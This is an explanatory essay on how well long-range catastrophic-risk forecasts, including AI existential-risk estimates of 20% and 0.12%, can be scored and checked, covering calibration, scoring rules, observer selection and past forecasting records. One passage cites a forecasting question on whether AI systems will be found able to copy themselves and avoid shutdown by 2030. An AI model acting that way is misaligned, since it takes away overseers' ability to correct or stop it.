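# How well can long-range catastrophic-risk probabilities be forecast and checked?

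## What a probability of catastrophe claims, and what it means to check one

A forecast of catastrophic risk is the probability someone assigns to a rare and very harmful event, such as a nuclear war, a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, or human extinction. Researchers gather these forecasts from surveys and forecasting tournaments or calculate them with risk models, and people cite them in debates about prevention and regulation. A forecasting question resolves when people know its outcome and can score the answers. The time between a forecast and its resolution is the forecast's horizon. Many catastrophic-risk forecasts are long-range, meaning their horizon is ten years or more.

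Such forecasts can differ by a factor of more than 100. In 2023, two groups of eleven people spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing about artificial intelligence. The "concerned" group consisted of domain experts, who specialize in the risk but usually have no scored forecasting record. Most of the "skeptics" were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the median member of the concerned group ended with a 20% probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The median skeptic ended with 0.12%.

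It is hard to say what could show either group to be wrong. If no such catastrophe happens by 2100, neither group would be surprised, since the skeptics gave that outcome a 99.88% probability and the concerned group gave it 80%. Someone who had begun evenly split between the two estimates would then favour the skeptics by about 56 to 44. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, favouring the concerned group by a factor of about 167, but it might leave nobody alive to assess the forecasts.

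### Degree of belief and frequency

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) lists five meanings of the word "probability". Two of them matter for forecasts of catastrophe. The first is the frequency view, which defines the probability of an event as the share of cases in which it happens over a long series, like the share of heads in many tosses of a coin. A comparison table in *Probability interpretations* marks this view as the one that does not allow for single cases, and the years between now and 2100 will happen only once.

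On the subjective view, a probability is a person's degree of belief, so a one-off event can have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the classic measure: your degree of belief in an event is the price at which you would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 20% would think 20 pence a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it happens. A skeptic's fair price would be about a tenth of a penny. The definition works poorly when the event would make the prize worthless, as with a bet that a man in Britain placed during the solar eclipse of August 1999, which would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. Philosophers avoid this problem by asking what price a person considers fair, whether or not any money changes hands.

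A single number may still not show how much evidence such a belief rests on. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, describes a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Judging by the sides you have seen, the probability of a star is 1/3. But you have evidence for a star on only one side of the six, which gives what Lohn calls a Belief of 1/6, and evidence against a star on only two, which leaves a Plausibility of 4/6. The gap between those fractions is ignorance, and he argues that in AI risk, ignorance far outweighs randomness. A forecaster who says 25% might have ample evidence, a quarter of it pointing to catastrophe, or almost no evidence that happens to split in the same proportion. Lohn would have policymakers also ask experts how strong the evidence for the catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is. The answers would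 tell policymakers more about the basis for the 25% but would not make it any easier to check, and Lohn concedes that Belief and Plausibility are also attempts to quantify the unknowable.

In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, says that policy debates already assume these risks are large enough to matter, usually without anyone naming a figure that others could dispute. That is a reason to state the number anyway, though Karger also says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains."

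### Calibration

Even if a probability is only a degree of belief, it can be checked against frequencies once the same person has made many judgements. A single judgement seems to leave nothing to test, because a person who sincerely holds 20% has reported that belief correctly. Over many judgements, a forecaster is calibrated if events given a 10% probability happen about one time in ten, and likewise for the other probabilities stated. The statistician Dawid points out in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that this does not require repeated trials under constant conditions. The events can all be different, and nobody has to suppose that a particular day has a "true" probability of rain. Dawid later built a general theory of probability on that basis in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (1985). In principle, then, one could pool a person's forecasts about wars, epidemics and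 reactor accidents and count how often the events given each probability happened.

Three imaginary forecasters show what the count does and does not pick up. Each gives a probability of rain on ten successive days.

| Days | Did it rain? | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | No | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| 5 | Yes | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| 6–9 | Yes | 80% | 50% | 70% |
| 10 | No | 80% | 50% | 30% |

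Ada forecast a 20% chance of rain on five days, and it rained on one of them. She forecast 80% on the other five, and it rained on four. She is calibrated because it rained as often as she forecast. Ben is calibrated too, although he knows only that it rains on half the days at this time of year and says 50% every time. His figure is the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past, and it doesn't distinguish the days when rain is more likely. Dawid makes the same point about a forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency of rain, and his paper also includes a way to detect such a forecaster. The method can be applied here by counting only the days that follow a rainy day, which anyone can select before the next outcome is known. It rained on four of those five days, which matches the 80% Ada gave each time but not Ben's 50%.

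Cleo is badly calibrated, because it rained every time she said 70% and never when she said 30%. Yet she was closer to the truth than Ben on all ten days. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* mentions this as a reason some philosophers think calibration is a poor measure of belief. A listener with a long record of Cleo's forecasts could correct for her timidity by reading her 70% as near certainty. Nobody can correct the 20% or the 0.12% this way, because there is no such record for those forecasts.

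*The calibration question* (1984) raises the more basic objection that long-run frequency is irrelevant to the probability of any one event. It proposes treating calibration as a property of a person's whole body of opinion. This seems logically right. A good record gives you grounds to trust a forecaster, but any one of their probabilities may still be bad.

### Scoring a forecast

Forecasting platforms grade people with scores on which Ada does better than Ben. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Over the ten days, Ada averages 0.16, Ben 0.25 and Cleo, despite her poor calibration, 0.09. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and its best possible value is zero. *Proper scoring rules for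 estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes that the public site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and that Metaculus, a similar site, uses the logarithmic score.

Take the forecast of 20%. If no catastrophe happens, its Brier score is 0.2² = 0.04 and its logarithmic score is ln 0.8 = −0.22. If the catastrophe happens, the scores are 0.8² = 0.64 and ln 0.2 = −1.61. The same arithmetic for both groups gives:

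| Forecast | Brier, no catastrophe | Brier, catastrophe | Logarithmic, no catastrophe | Logarithmic, catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 0.12% | 0.0000014 | 0.998 | −0.0012 | −6.73 |

The choice between the two scores matters for very small probabilities. If a catastrophe happened, a forecaster who had said 0.12% and another who had said one in a million would get almost the same Brier score, because that score cannot exceed 1, but their logarithmic scores would be −6.7 and −13.8.

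Both are proper scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and as strictly proper if no other report does as well. Suppose a forecaster believes p and reports q. The expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is smallest when q = p. The expected logarithmic score, p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), is also best only when q = p.

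The Brier result depends on squaring the difference between forecast and outcome. If the penalty were the absolute difference, a person who believed the probability was 20% would expect a penalty of 0.2 + 0.6q for reporting q, and would do best to report zero. *Scoring Rules* explains that the quadratic penalty removes the temptation to push forecasts all the way to 0 or 1, and Ziegel, in *Proper scoring rules*, credits Brier with showing in 1950 that forecasters cannot game the quadratic score on yes-or-no events.

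That proof assumes that the forecaster is scored whether or not the event happens. Extinction breaks this assumption because nobody would survive to do the scoring. A forecaster who believes the probability is p and reports q then expects a penalty of only (1 − p)q², which is smallest at q = 0 whatever the value of p. A promise to score forecasts in 2100 therefore gives someone who believes the probability is 20% a reason to report zero.

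### What weather forecasters have

Dawid reports from studies of the 1970s that experienced weather forecasters are generally well calibrated. It helps a good deal that they forecast the same few kinds of event every day and know how all their earlier forecasts turned out before they make the next one.

Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster, one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, must expect to be calibrated when each outcome is known before the next forecast. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) showed in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that without this feedback, forecasters can expect calibration on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent of one another. Forecasts of catastrophe rarely meet this condition. Someone who underestimates how well societies absorb shocks will probably overestimate the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and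 Karger mentions that people's beliefs about different risks were correlated in an earlier tournament.

The 2100 question has none of the weather forecaster's advantages, because it is not repeated and its outcome is not known quickly. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) discuss the lack of repetition in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models largely drafted and human researchers checked. They point out that the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, is a one-time event that has not occurred, so no forecast of it has resolved. The 2100 question also takes so long to resolve that a forecaster who was thirty in 2023 would be 107 by then.

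A rain gauge can show whether it rained, but people disagree about how much destruction makes a catastrophe existential. Even a precise definition can be hard to apply. The 2023 study counted a collapse as unrecoverable only if world population stayed below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. If civilisation collapsed in 2090, survivors could not tell in 2100, or for a very long time afterwards, whether the collapse met that definition, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecast.

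Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of catastrophe can also change the outcome. A published probability of 20% can attract money and researchers to the problem or lead to regulation, an effect that Sarma and colleagues call reflexivity. If the response prevents the catastrophe, the record will show a 20% forecast followed by no catastrophe, just as it would if there had never been any danger.

### Four kinds of check

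Someone who wants to test the 20% or the 0.12% can compare it with the outcome, with similar forecasts that have resolved, with early indicators, or with the forecaster's other estimates.

The only direct test of a forecast is its outcome. For a single question about 2100, the outcome comes too late, and if there is no catastrophe, which is more likely, it barely shows which of the two groups gave the more accurate probability. Questions with shorter horizons, such as whether a reactor will have a serious accident this year, provide more outcomes, but judging forecasts of rare events usefully can take a very large number of them.

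Past forecasts are available now. The argument for using them is that people or methods that did well on resolved questions deserve more trust on an unresolved one, but skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters may be well calibrated on short-range, precisely worded questions, such as whether an AI system will reach a given test score by next year, and poorly calibrated on distant, vague ones. They also find no empirical basis for weighing a superforecaster's record against a specialist's knowledge of the subject, and that contrast is much of what separates the skeptics from the concerned group.

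An indicator question is one that resolves early and whose answer should change the estimate of the distant catastrophe. The groups in the 2023 study considered whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar body would find by 2030 that such systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. How the answer affects a forecast for 2100 depends on the forecaster's own view of how the early event is connected to the late one, and nobody can observe that connection. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how far a group that is right about the AI of 2030 should be trusted about the end of the century.

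Probabilities can be checked for internal consistency without waiting for the outcome. Suppose someone puts human extinction from AI at 3%, extinction from a pandemic at 2%, and extinction from one or the other at 4%. A bettor could buy a ticket from her for 4 pence that pays £1 if either cause ends humanity, and sell her a ticket on each separate cause for 3 pence and 2 pence. She pays 5 pence and receives 4, and any payouts cancel, so she loses a penny whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the converse, that nobody can make a Dutch book against a person whose probabilities obey the rules of probability.

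Estimates of 20% and 0.12% can both pass this test if each forecaster's other numbers fit. A forecaster with a very poor record can also pass it. Dawid imagines one who gives a middle value for each day's maximum temperature, which she thinks the actual maximum is as likely to exceed as not. Over a long period, the actual maximum exceeds her value on 80% of days. Dawid shows that, as long as she stays coherent, she must attribute the whole run to chance.

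## How much can outcomes reveal about rare-event forecasts?

Suppose one forecaster thinks a certain disaster has a 1% chance of happening in any given year and another thinks the chance is 0.1%. A year without the disaster has a 99% chance under the first forecast and a 99.9% chance under the second, so it shifts the odds toward the second by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. If the years are independent, n quiet years shift the odds by (0.999/0.99)ⁿ. Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 therefore takes ln 20 ÷ ln(0.999/0.99), which is 2.996 ÷ 0.00905, or about 331 quiet years. A disaster is ten times as likely under the first forecast, so a single one cancels out about 254 quiet years.

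Often there is no second forecaster, and people only want to know how high the risk could be, given that nothing has happened yet. If the chance per trial is p, the chance of no events in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A rate above 3/n is still possible, but it would produce no events in n trials less than 5% of the time.

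No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the 80 years from 1946 to 2025 count as independent trials, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3/80, or 3.75%, on the yearly risk. A constant risk of that size would give a 94% chance of nuclear use by 2100, so the record is compatible with almost any forecast. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would require a record of 3,000 years without nuclear use in war.

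### How many questions a score needs

The shortage of events also limits scoring rules. Suppose the two forecasters answer a long list of independent questions, one always saying 1% and the other always 0.1%, and the events happen 1% of the time. When an event doesn't happen, the 0.1% forecaster has the better Brier score, by 0.01² − 0.001² = 0.000099. When an event happens, the 1% forecaster has the better score, by 0.999² − 0.99² = 0.017901. On average, the 1% forecaster scores better by 0.01 × 0.017901 − 0.99 × 0.000099 = 0.000081 per question.

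Chance makes the gain on a single question vary with a standard deviation of 0.018 × √(0.01 × 0.99) = 0.00179, about 22 times the average gain. Over n questions, the standard error of the average is 0.00179/√n, so the average gain reaches two standard errors when √n = 2 × 0.00179 ÷ 0.000081, or about 44, which takes about 1,960 questions. After 100 questions, there is a 37% chance that no event has happened, in which case the worse forecaster has the better score.

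The same calculation for other pairs of forecasts, and for the logarithmic score, gives these numbers of questions:

| True chance | Other forecaster says | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 64 | 74 |
| 10% | 1% | 180 | 100 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1,960 | 1,070 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 19,700 | 10,800 |

The top row is typical of forecasting tournaments. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) describes the tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies, which gave superforecasters their name. The organisers asked more than 400 questions over four years, choosing events that experts gave a 10% to 90% chance of happening. That is more than enough questions to distinguish an 80% probability from 60%, but far too few to distinguish 1% from 0.1%.

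Luck affects scores even on ordinary questions. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) describes a contest of 100 questions whose true probabilities run evenly from 5% to 95%, and reports that a player who always stated those probabilities would have an average total score of 16.75. Chance alone would give that total a standard deviation of about 1.8. Comparing two people on the same questions removes some of this luck, which is why 64 questions can be enough.

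*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends the logarithmic score for low-probability events. The table supports this recommendation, since switching to it roughly halves the number of questions in the bottom two rows, although more than a thousand remain.

### 20% against 0.12%

In the 2023 study, the concerned group put the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. If the risk is the same every year over those 77 years, these forecasts imply annual risks of about 0.29% and 0.0016%. The chance of reaching 2050 without a catastrophe is then 0.8^(27/77), or 92.5%, on the concerned group's forecast and 99.96% on the skeptics', a ratio of 1.08. Someone who began by considering the two forecasts equally likely to be right would, after 27 years without a catastrophe, give the skeptics' forecast a 52% probability and the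 concerned group's 48%.

The yearly risk may not be constant. Many people who worry about AI expect the danger to come in a short period, perhaps when AI systems first become more capable than people. The table keeps the skeptics' yearly risk constant and spreads the 20% over time in different ways.

| When the 20% risk falls | Chance of no catastrophe by 2050 | Shift towards the skeptics by 2050 | Shift by 2100 |
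|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly from 2023 to 2100 | 92.5% | 1.08 | 1.25 |
| All in the 2030s | 80% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Half in the 2030s, half in the 2060s | 90% | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| All in the 2060s | 100% | 1.00 | 1.25 |

If the risk is concentrated early in the forecast period, the evidence arrives sooner but is no stronger. However the risk is spread over time, the absence of a catastrophe can count against a forecast of P by a factor of at most 1/(1 − P), which is 1.25 for a forecast of 20%. A factor of 20 would require a forecast of at least 95%.

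The timing a forecaster assigned to the risk has a larger effect on what they should expect next. If no catastrophe has happened by 2050, someone who put the whole 20% in the 2030s should think the danger is over, while someone who spread it evenly should still see a 13.5% chance of catastrophe in the remaining fifty years.

### Pooling risks and forecasters

If one risk produces too few events, one remedy is to count many risks together. With forecasts of 1% and 0.1% for each of 100 independent disasters, 331 disaster-years would accumulate in less than four years. This can't be done for extinction, since the first event would end the count, but it could work for smaller disasters such as epidemics, reactor accidents and local wars.

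The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. If every pair of questions has a correlation of ρ, then n questions carry only as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.05, 2,000 questions carry about as much information as 20 independent ones, and adding more questions can't raise that number above 20. Correlations like this can easily arise, because a single large war could cause a famine, an epidemic and a financial crash in the same year. A forecaster who had given all three a low probability would then look badly wrong on all of them because of one mistake, but would look very accurate in a year without a war.

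Adding forecasters can cancel out individual errors, though it creates no new outcomes to check the forecasts against. Suppose each person's estimate is typically too high or too low by a factor of ten. If 100 people make independent errors, their average (taken on a logarithmic scale) is typically wrong by a factor of only 1.26. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically wrong by a factor of about 5, and asking 1,000 people instead of 100 barely helps.

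People who study the same risk read the same papers and talk to each other, so their errors are probably correlated. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines a prominent thinker who puts the risk from some newly recognised danger at 5%. A few others base their own estimates on that number, and soon everyone else treats 5% as the moderate position because so many clever people hold it. If the prominent thinker had said 0.1%, that might have become the consensus instead. This hypothetical example shows why close agreement within a group may not be a sign of accuracy.

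### What survivors can count

Extinction leaves nobody to record it, so the surviving records can mislead. Imagine 1,000 civilisations, each with a 1% chance of extinction every year. After 331 years, about 36 are left, with no extinctions in their records. Applying the rule of three, each would wrongly conclude that its yearly risk is probably below 0.9%. If people could survive the disaster, the other roughly 964 civilisations would be there to report it. This bias is called an observer-selection effect.

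*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a particle accelerator safety assessment that overlooked this effect. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, some people feared that its collisions might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more strange matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years, and the Moon and stars are still there. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in this reasoning. Even if such disasters had destroyed most planets, anyone alive to consider the question would be living on one that survived.

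Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the effect with a model of when planets form. If planet-destroying events were common, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that, even after this correction, the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues note that the correction relies on a complex model of planet formation and on disputed reasoning about observers.

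People disagree about whether survival is evidence at all. On one view, anybody who examines the record is bound to find that humanity has survived, whatever the risk was, so survival is not evidence about the risk and the factor of 1.08 for reaching 2050 should be 1. On the opposing view, a woman alive in 2023 does not know whether humanity will reach 2050. The chance is 92.5% on one estimate and 99.96% on the other. If she is alive in 2050, she has learned something and can update by a factor of 1.08 in the ordinary way. The opposing view seems right for forecasts by people who were already alive.

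The distant past is harder to interpret because no observers existed beforehand to see whether the Earth would survive. Suppose the laws of nature are either safe, leaving 999 of every 1,000 inhabited planets intact, or dangerous, leaving one. Some philosophers hold that your existence favours theories on which more observers exist, so finding yourself alive favours the safe laws by 999 to 1. You would get the same ratio without correcting for the fact that only survivors can observe. Others hold that the number of observers is irrelevant. Both sets of laws imply that whoever exists will see an intact planet, so on this view finding yourself alive favours neither. Philosophers have not agreed on which rule to follow.

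Forecasters can sometimes avoid the problem by looking at events that people would have survived. For example, if dangerous collisions had been destroying distant stars, astronomers would still be alive to notice that the stars were missing.

### When the calculation may be wrong

Scientists sometimes calculate a risk so small that no record could ever test it. Ord and colleagues argue that readers should not take such a figure at face value. If X is the catastrophe and A is the event that the report's argument is sound, the report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The probability people need is

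P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A),

where ¬A means that the argument has a flaw.

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the probability of catastrophe, making the total about a thousand times the reported figure. The report's own estimate hardly affects the total, which would still be about one in a million if the estimate were one in a trillion.

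A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw may be generous to the report. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and plenty of flawed papers never reach that point. They divide the possible flaws into three kinds:

- Theories can be wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew about radioactive heating.
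- A sound theory can lead to a bad model. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers had left out a reaction involving lithium-7.
- Calculations can contain slips. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

The strange-matter analysis behind the New York collider's safety report used about 30 steps to put the risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

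Some people feared that collisions in the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole. Ord and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it. With 6.5 billion people on Earth at the time, the probability of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it would be overly bold to assume this without a substantial argument. The collider has since run for some fifteen years without harm, but by the rule of three, that record gives an upper bound of nearly 20% a year on the probability of disaster, which does little to show whether the risk was acceptably low.

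Additional arguments can reduce the chance of error further. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, and the flaws are independent, both will fail only one time in a million. The physicists Giddings and Mangano made several arguments that the Geneva collider was safe. They argued that any black holes it produced would evaporate, and that if they did not, they would probably also be unable to lose their electric charge. They then showed that any black holes able to destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

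In general, a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower than reported, but a risk reported as one in a billion has far more room to be higher than lower. Ord and colleagues also allow for a flaw in their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure should stand, the remaining 10% raises the estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

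A bigger difficulty is P(X | ¬A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest number to estimate. The correction for a possibly flawed argument is large only if there was already some reason to fear the catastrophe. A flawed proof that dropping a pencil is safe, for example, doesn't make dropping one dangerous. Deciding how much reason for fear there was takes the same kind of judgement that the calculation was supposed to replace.

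The skeptics' 0.12% is different because it is a belief, so it should already include each skeptic's doubts about her own reasoning. If it doesn't, the formula shows how much including them would change her estimate. Suppose she sees a 10% chance that her whole picture of AI is wrong, and thinks the concerned group's 20% would be right in that case. Her estimate should then be 0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.1%, about 18 times her original figure. A member of the concerned group with the same amount of doubt would move only from 20% to 18%.

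### Yes-or-no questions and the size of losses

The calculations so far have counted events without measuring their severity. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the superforecasters, addressed severity in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013). They contrasted yes-or-no predictions with real exposures, whose size can vary enormously. An election has one winner, but a war can kill a thousand people or many millions. They wrote that in the early twentieth century a few observers saw that the great powers might go to war, but almost nobody foresaw that the war would kill twenty million people. Those few observers would have earned an excellent score on a yes-or-no question about war, even if they had not foreseen the death toll.

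Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, calculates how much we can underestimate expected losses if we know only the probability P that losses exceed some threshold K. Multiplying K by P gives the expected loss from events beyond the threshold if each is exactly K in size. For thin-tailed quantities such as human height, this is nearly right when K is large. Wars and epidemics are fat-tailed, meaning that a few enormous events account for much of the total. If the chance of exceeding x falls in proportion to x^(−α) and α is above 1, the true expected loss from events beyond the threshold is α/(α − 1) times KP.

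Suppose two diseases each have a 1% chance this year of killing more than a million people. If the tail exponent α is 2 for the first disease and 1.1 for the second, the expected deaths from outbreaks above that threshold are 20,000 and 110,000, whereas multiplying 1% by a million gives 10,000 for both. A forecaster who said 1% for each would get the same score on both, although the second disease's expected deaths are more than five times as high.

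This objection has less force for extinction, which is a yes-or-no event with a fixed number of deaths. It matters a great deal for wars and pandemics that leave survivors, and for any question whose answer depends on the threshold chosen for "catastrophe".

Tetlock and Taleb came to disagree about how to prepare for extreme risks. Karger and colleagues, who include Tetlock, say the two men never completed the 2013 paper, partly because Taleb preferred to make institutions "anti-fragile", able to withstand shocks or even benefit from them, however likely the shocks were. Tetlock thought protecting against every extreme risk would be so expensive that governments would have to choose among them, and would need to estimate probabilities to do so.

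In 2022 Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo called the superforecasting programme a "masquerade" that used sports-like tournaments to assess extreme risks. Tetlock and colleagues replied that the programme was meant to help intelligence analysts with questions that would resolve soon, not to assess extreme risks. On the short-term questions, its average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than its competitors'.

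They also discuss the other main objection to testing very small probabilities: it could take centuries to find out which forecasters are calibrated, and the result would still come from a single run of history. They mostly concede this, saying there are good statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to "fall toward zero for increasingly rare events", though neither they nor their critics know how quickly. Scoring also becomes harder for rarer events. As the table above shows, each tenfold drop in probability requires about ten times as many questions, so a method might work for very rare events without anyone being able to show it.

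Tetlock and colleagues argue for continuing to make such forecasts because precaution needs probabilities too. Without some way to dismiss far-fetched dangers, anyone with a frightening enough story could block genetically modified crops or a particle collider. They separate the accuracy of a warning from the decision about when to act on it. In an illustration loosely based on tournament results, when both groups catch half of the real threats, superforecasters raise false alarms in 16% of the other cases and ordinary forecasters in 31%. A government that especially wants to avoid missing threats can accept more false alarms from either group, but it will always do better with the superforecasters. However, the illustration uses events in the 10% to 90% range, and Tetlock and colleagues accept that such measures become unstable when events are very rare.

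Tetlock and colleagues claimed that the 2013 paper called the two approaches complementary. In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) reply that it meant the opposite. They argue that skill at estimating the chance of passing a threshold provides no information about the losses beyond it. A change in the world can even make large losses rarer while increasing the expected damage. They add that a small error in a probability can correspond to a huge error in the size of the event. For example, if α is 0.5, the event with a 0.1% chance is a hundred times as large as the one with a 1% chance. They put α for pandemics and wars well below 1.

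They would instead study the whole distribution of losses, especially its extreme end. That approach also struggles to estimate the chance of extinction. titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, whose death tolls closely followed the kind of curve Taleb describes. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a three-in-a-billion chance of extinction from terrorism over the next 50 years. But the data cover about three orders of magnitude, and the extension covers seven more. A slight downward bend in the curve could make the estimate a thousand times smaller, and the curve's slope had already varied a great deal within the period. Studying the tail of the distribution takes the size of losses into account, as Taleb wants, but estimates for its furthest part are as hard to check as a forecaster's 0.12%.

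Taleb and colleagues ask what practical difference it would make to refine the probability of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a president whose advisers, in the autumn of 2019, raise their estimate of the chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. That change seems more likely to alter a decision. About 180 independent questions would be enough to show whether the advisers can tell 1% from 10%.

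## The record of past long-range forecasts and risk calculations

People in the 1960s were already forecasting what the world would be like in 2000, so the target dates of many long-range forecasts have now passed. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was making long-range forecasts about its own work, wanted to know how accurate the old ones had been. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reports that he found a few large evaluations and commissioned another, but concludes that it is hard to learn much from any of them.

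Many old forecasts are too vague to score as right or wrong. In 1964 forecasters expected "reliable" weather forecasts to come into use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Others that year expected a central data store with "wide access" by 1991. The internet could fit that description in any of several decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands of users or billions.

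A precise forecast that came close may still show little skill. In 1980 forecasters expected world population to grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. But simply extending the growth rate of the late 1970s, about 1.8% a year, would have given 6.4 billion. Muehlhauser found that most forecasting exercises include no such baseline, so nobody can tell how hard the questions were.

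Most of the forecasters also did not say how sure they were, so nobody can measure their calibration. Often there was no plan to check the answers, and as far as Muehlhauser could tell, the organisers of even the best-known studies never checked them.

Forecasts of when AI will match human abilities have had similar problems. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 such predictions. More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. The predictions looked much the same whether they came from experts or other people, and whether they had already failed or were still open. More recent surveys collect probabilities, but the answers depend heavily on how human-level AI is defined. In a survey of AI researchers cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at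 every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A year earlier, the median date for the first of these had been 2060.

### Nuclear proliferation and borders, up to 25 years ahead

Most forecasts in Tetlock's tournaments had horizons of only one to six months. He once said there was no evidence that anyone could forecast politics or economics ten years ahead beyond "the excruciatingly obvious". But in 1988 and 1997 he had also asked experts some questions with much longer horizons, and by 2022 the outcomes of the 25-year forecasts were known. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored these forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

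In 1988, 13 people, four of them specialists in nuclear weapons, estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power, after at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people, 11 of them specialists, answered similar questions. They also estimated the probabilities of 40 possible border changes and secessions, and nine of them were specialists in that subject. The non-specialists were highly educated too. Everyone spent about a minute on each country and answered on a scale from 0 to 100% in steps of ten.

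Tetlock and colleagues compared the resulting Brier scores with two simple rules. The no-change rule always gives a probability of zero. The base-rate rule gives every candidate the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened in that period. The base-rate rule is a demanding standard because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known that share.

| Subject and horizon | Share of events that happened | No-change rule | Base-rate rule | Non-specialists | Specialists |
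|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

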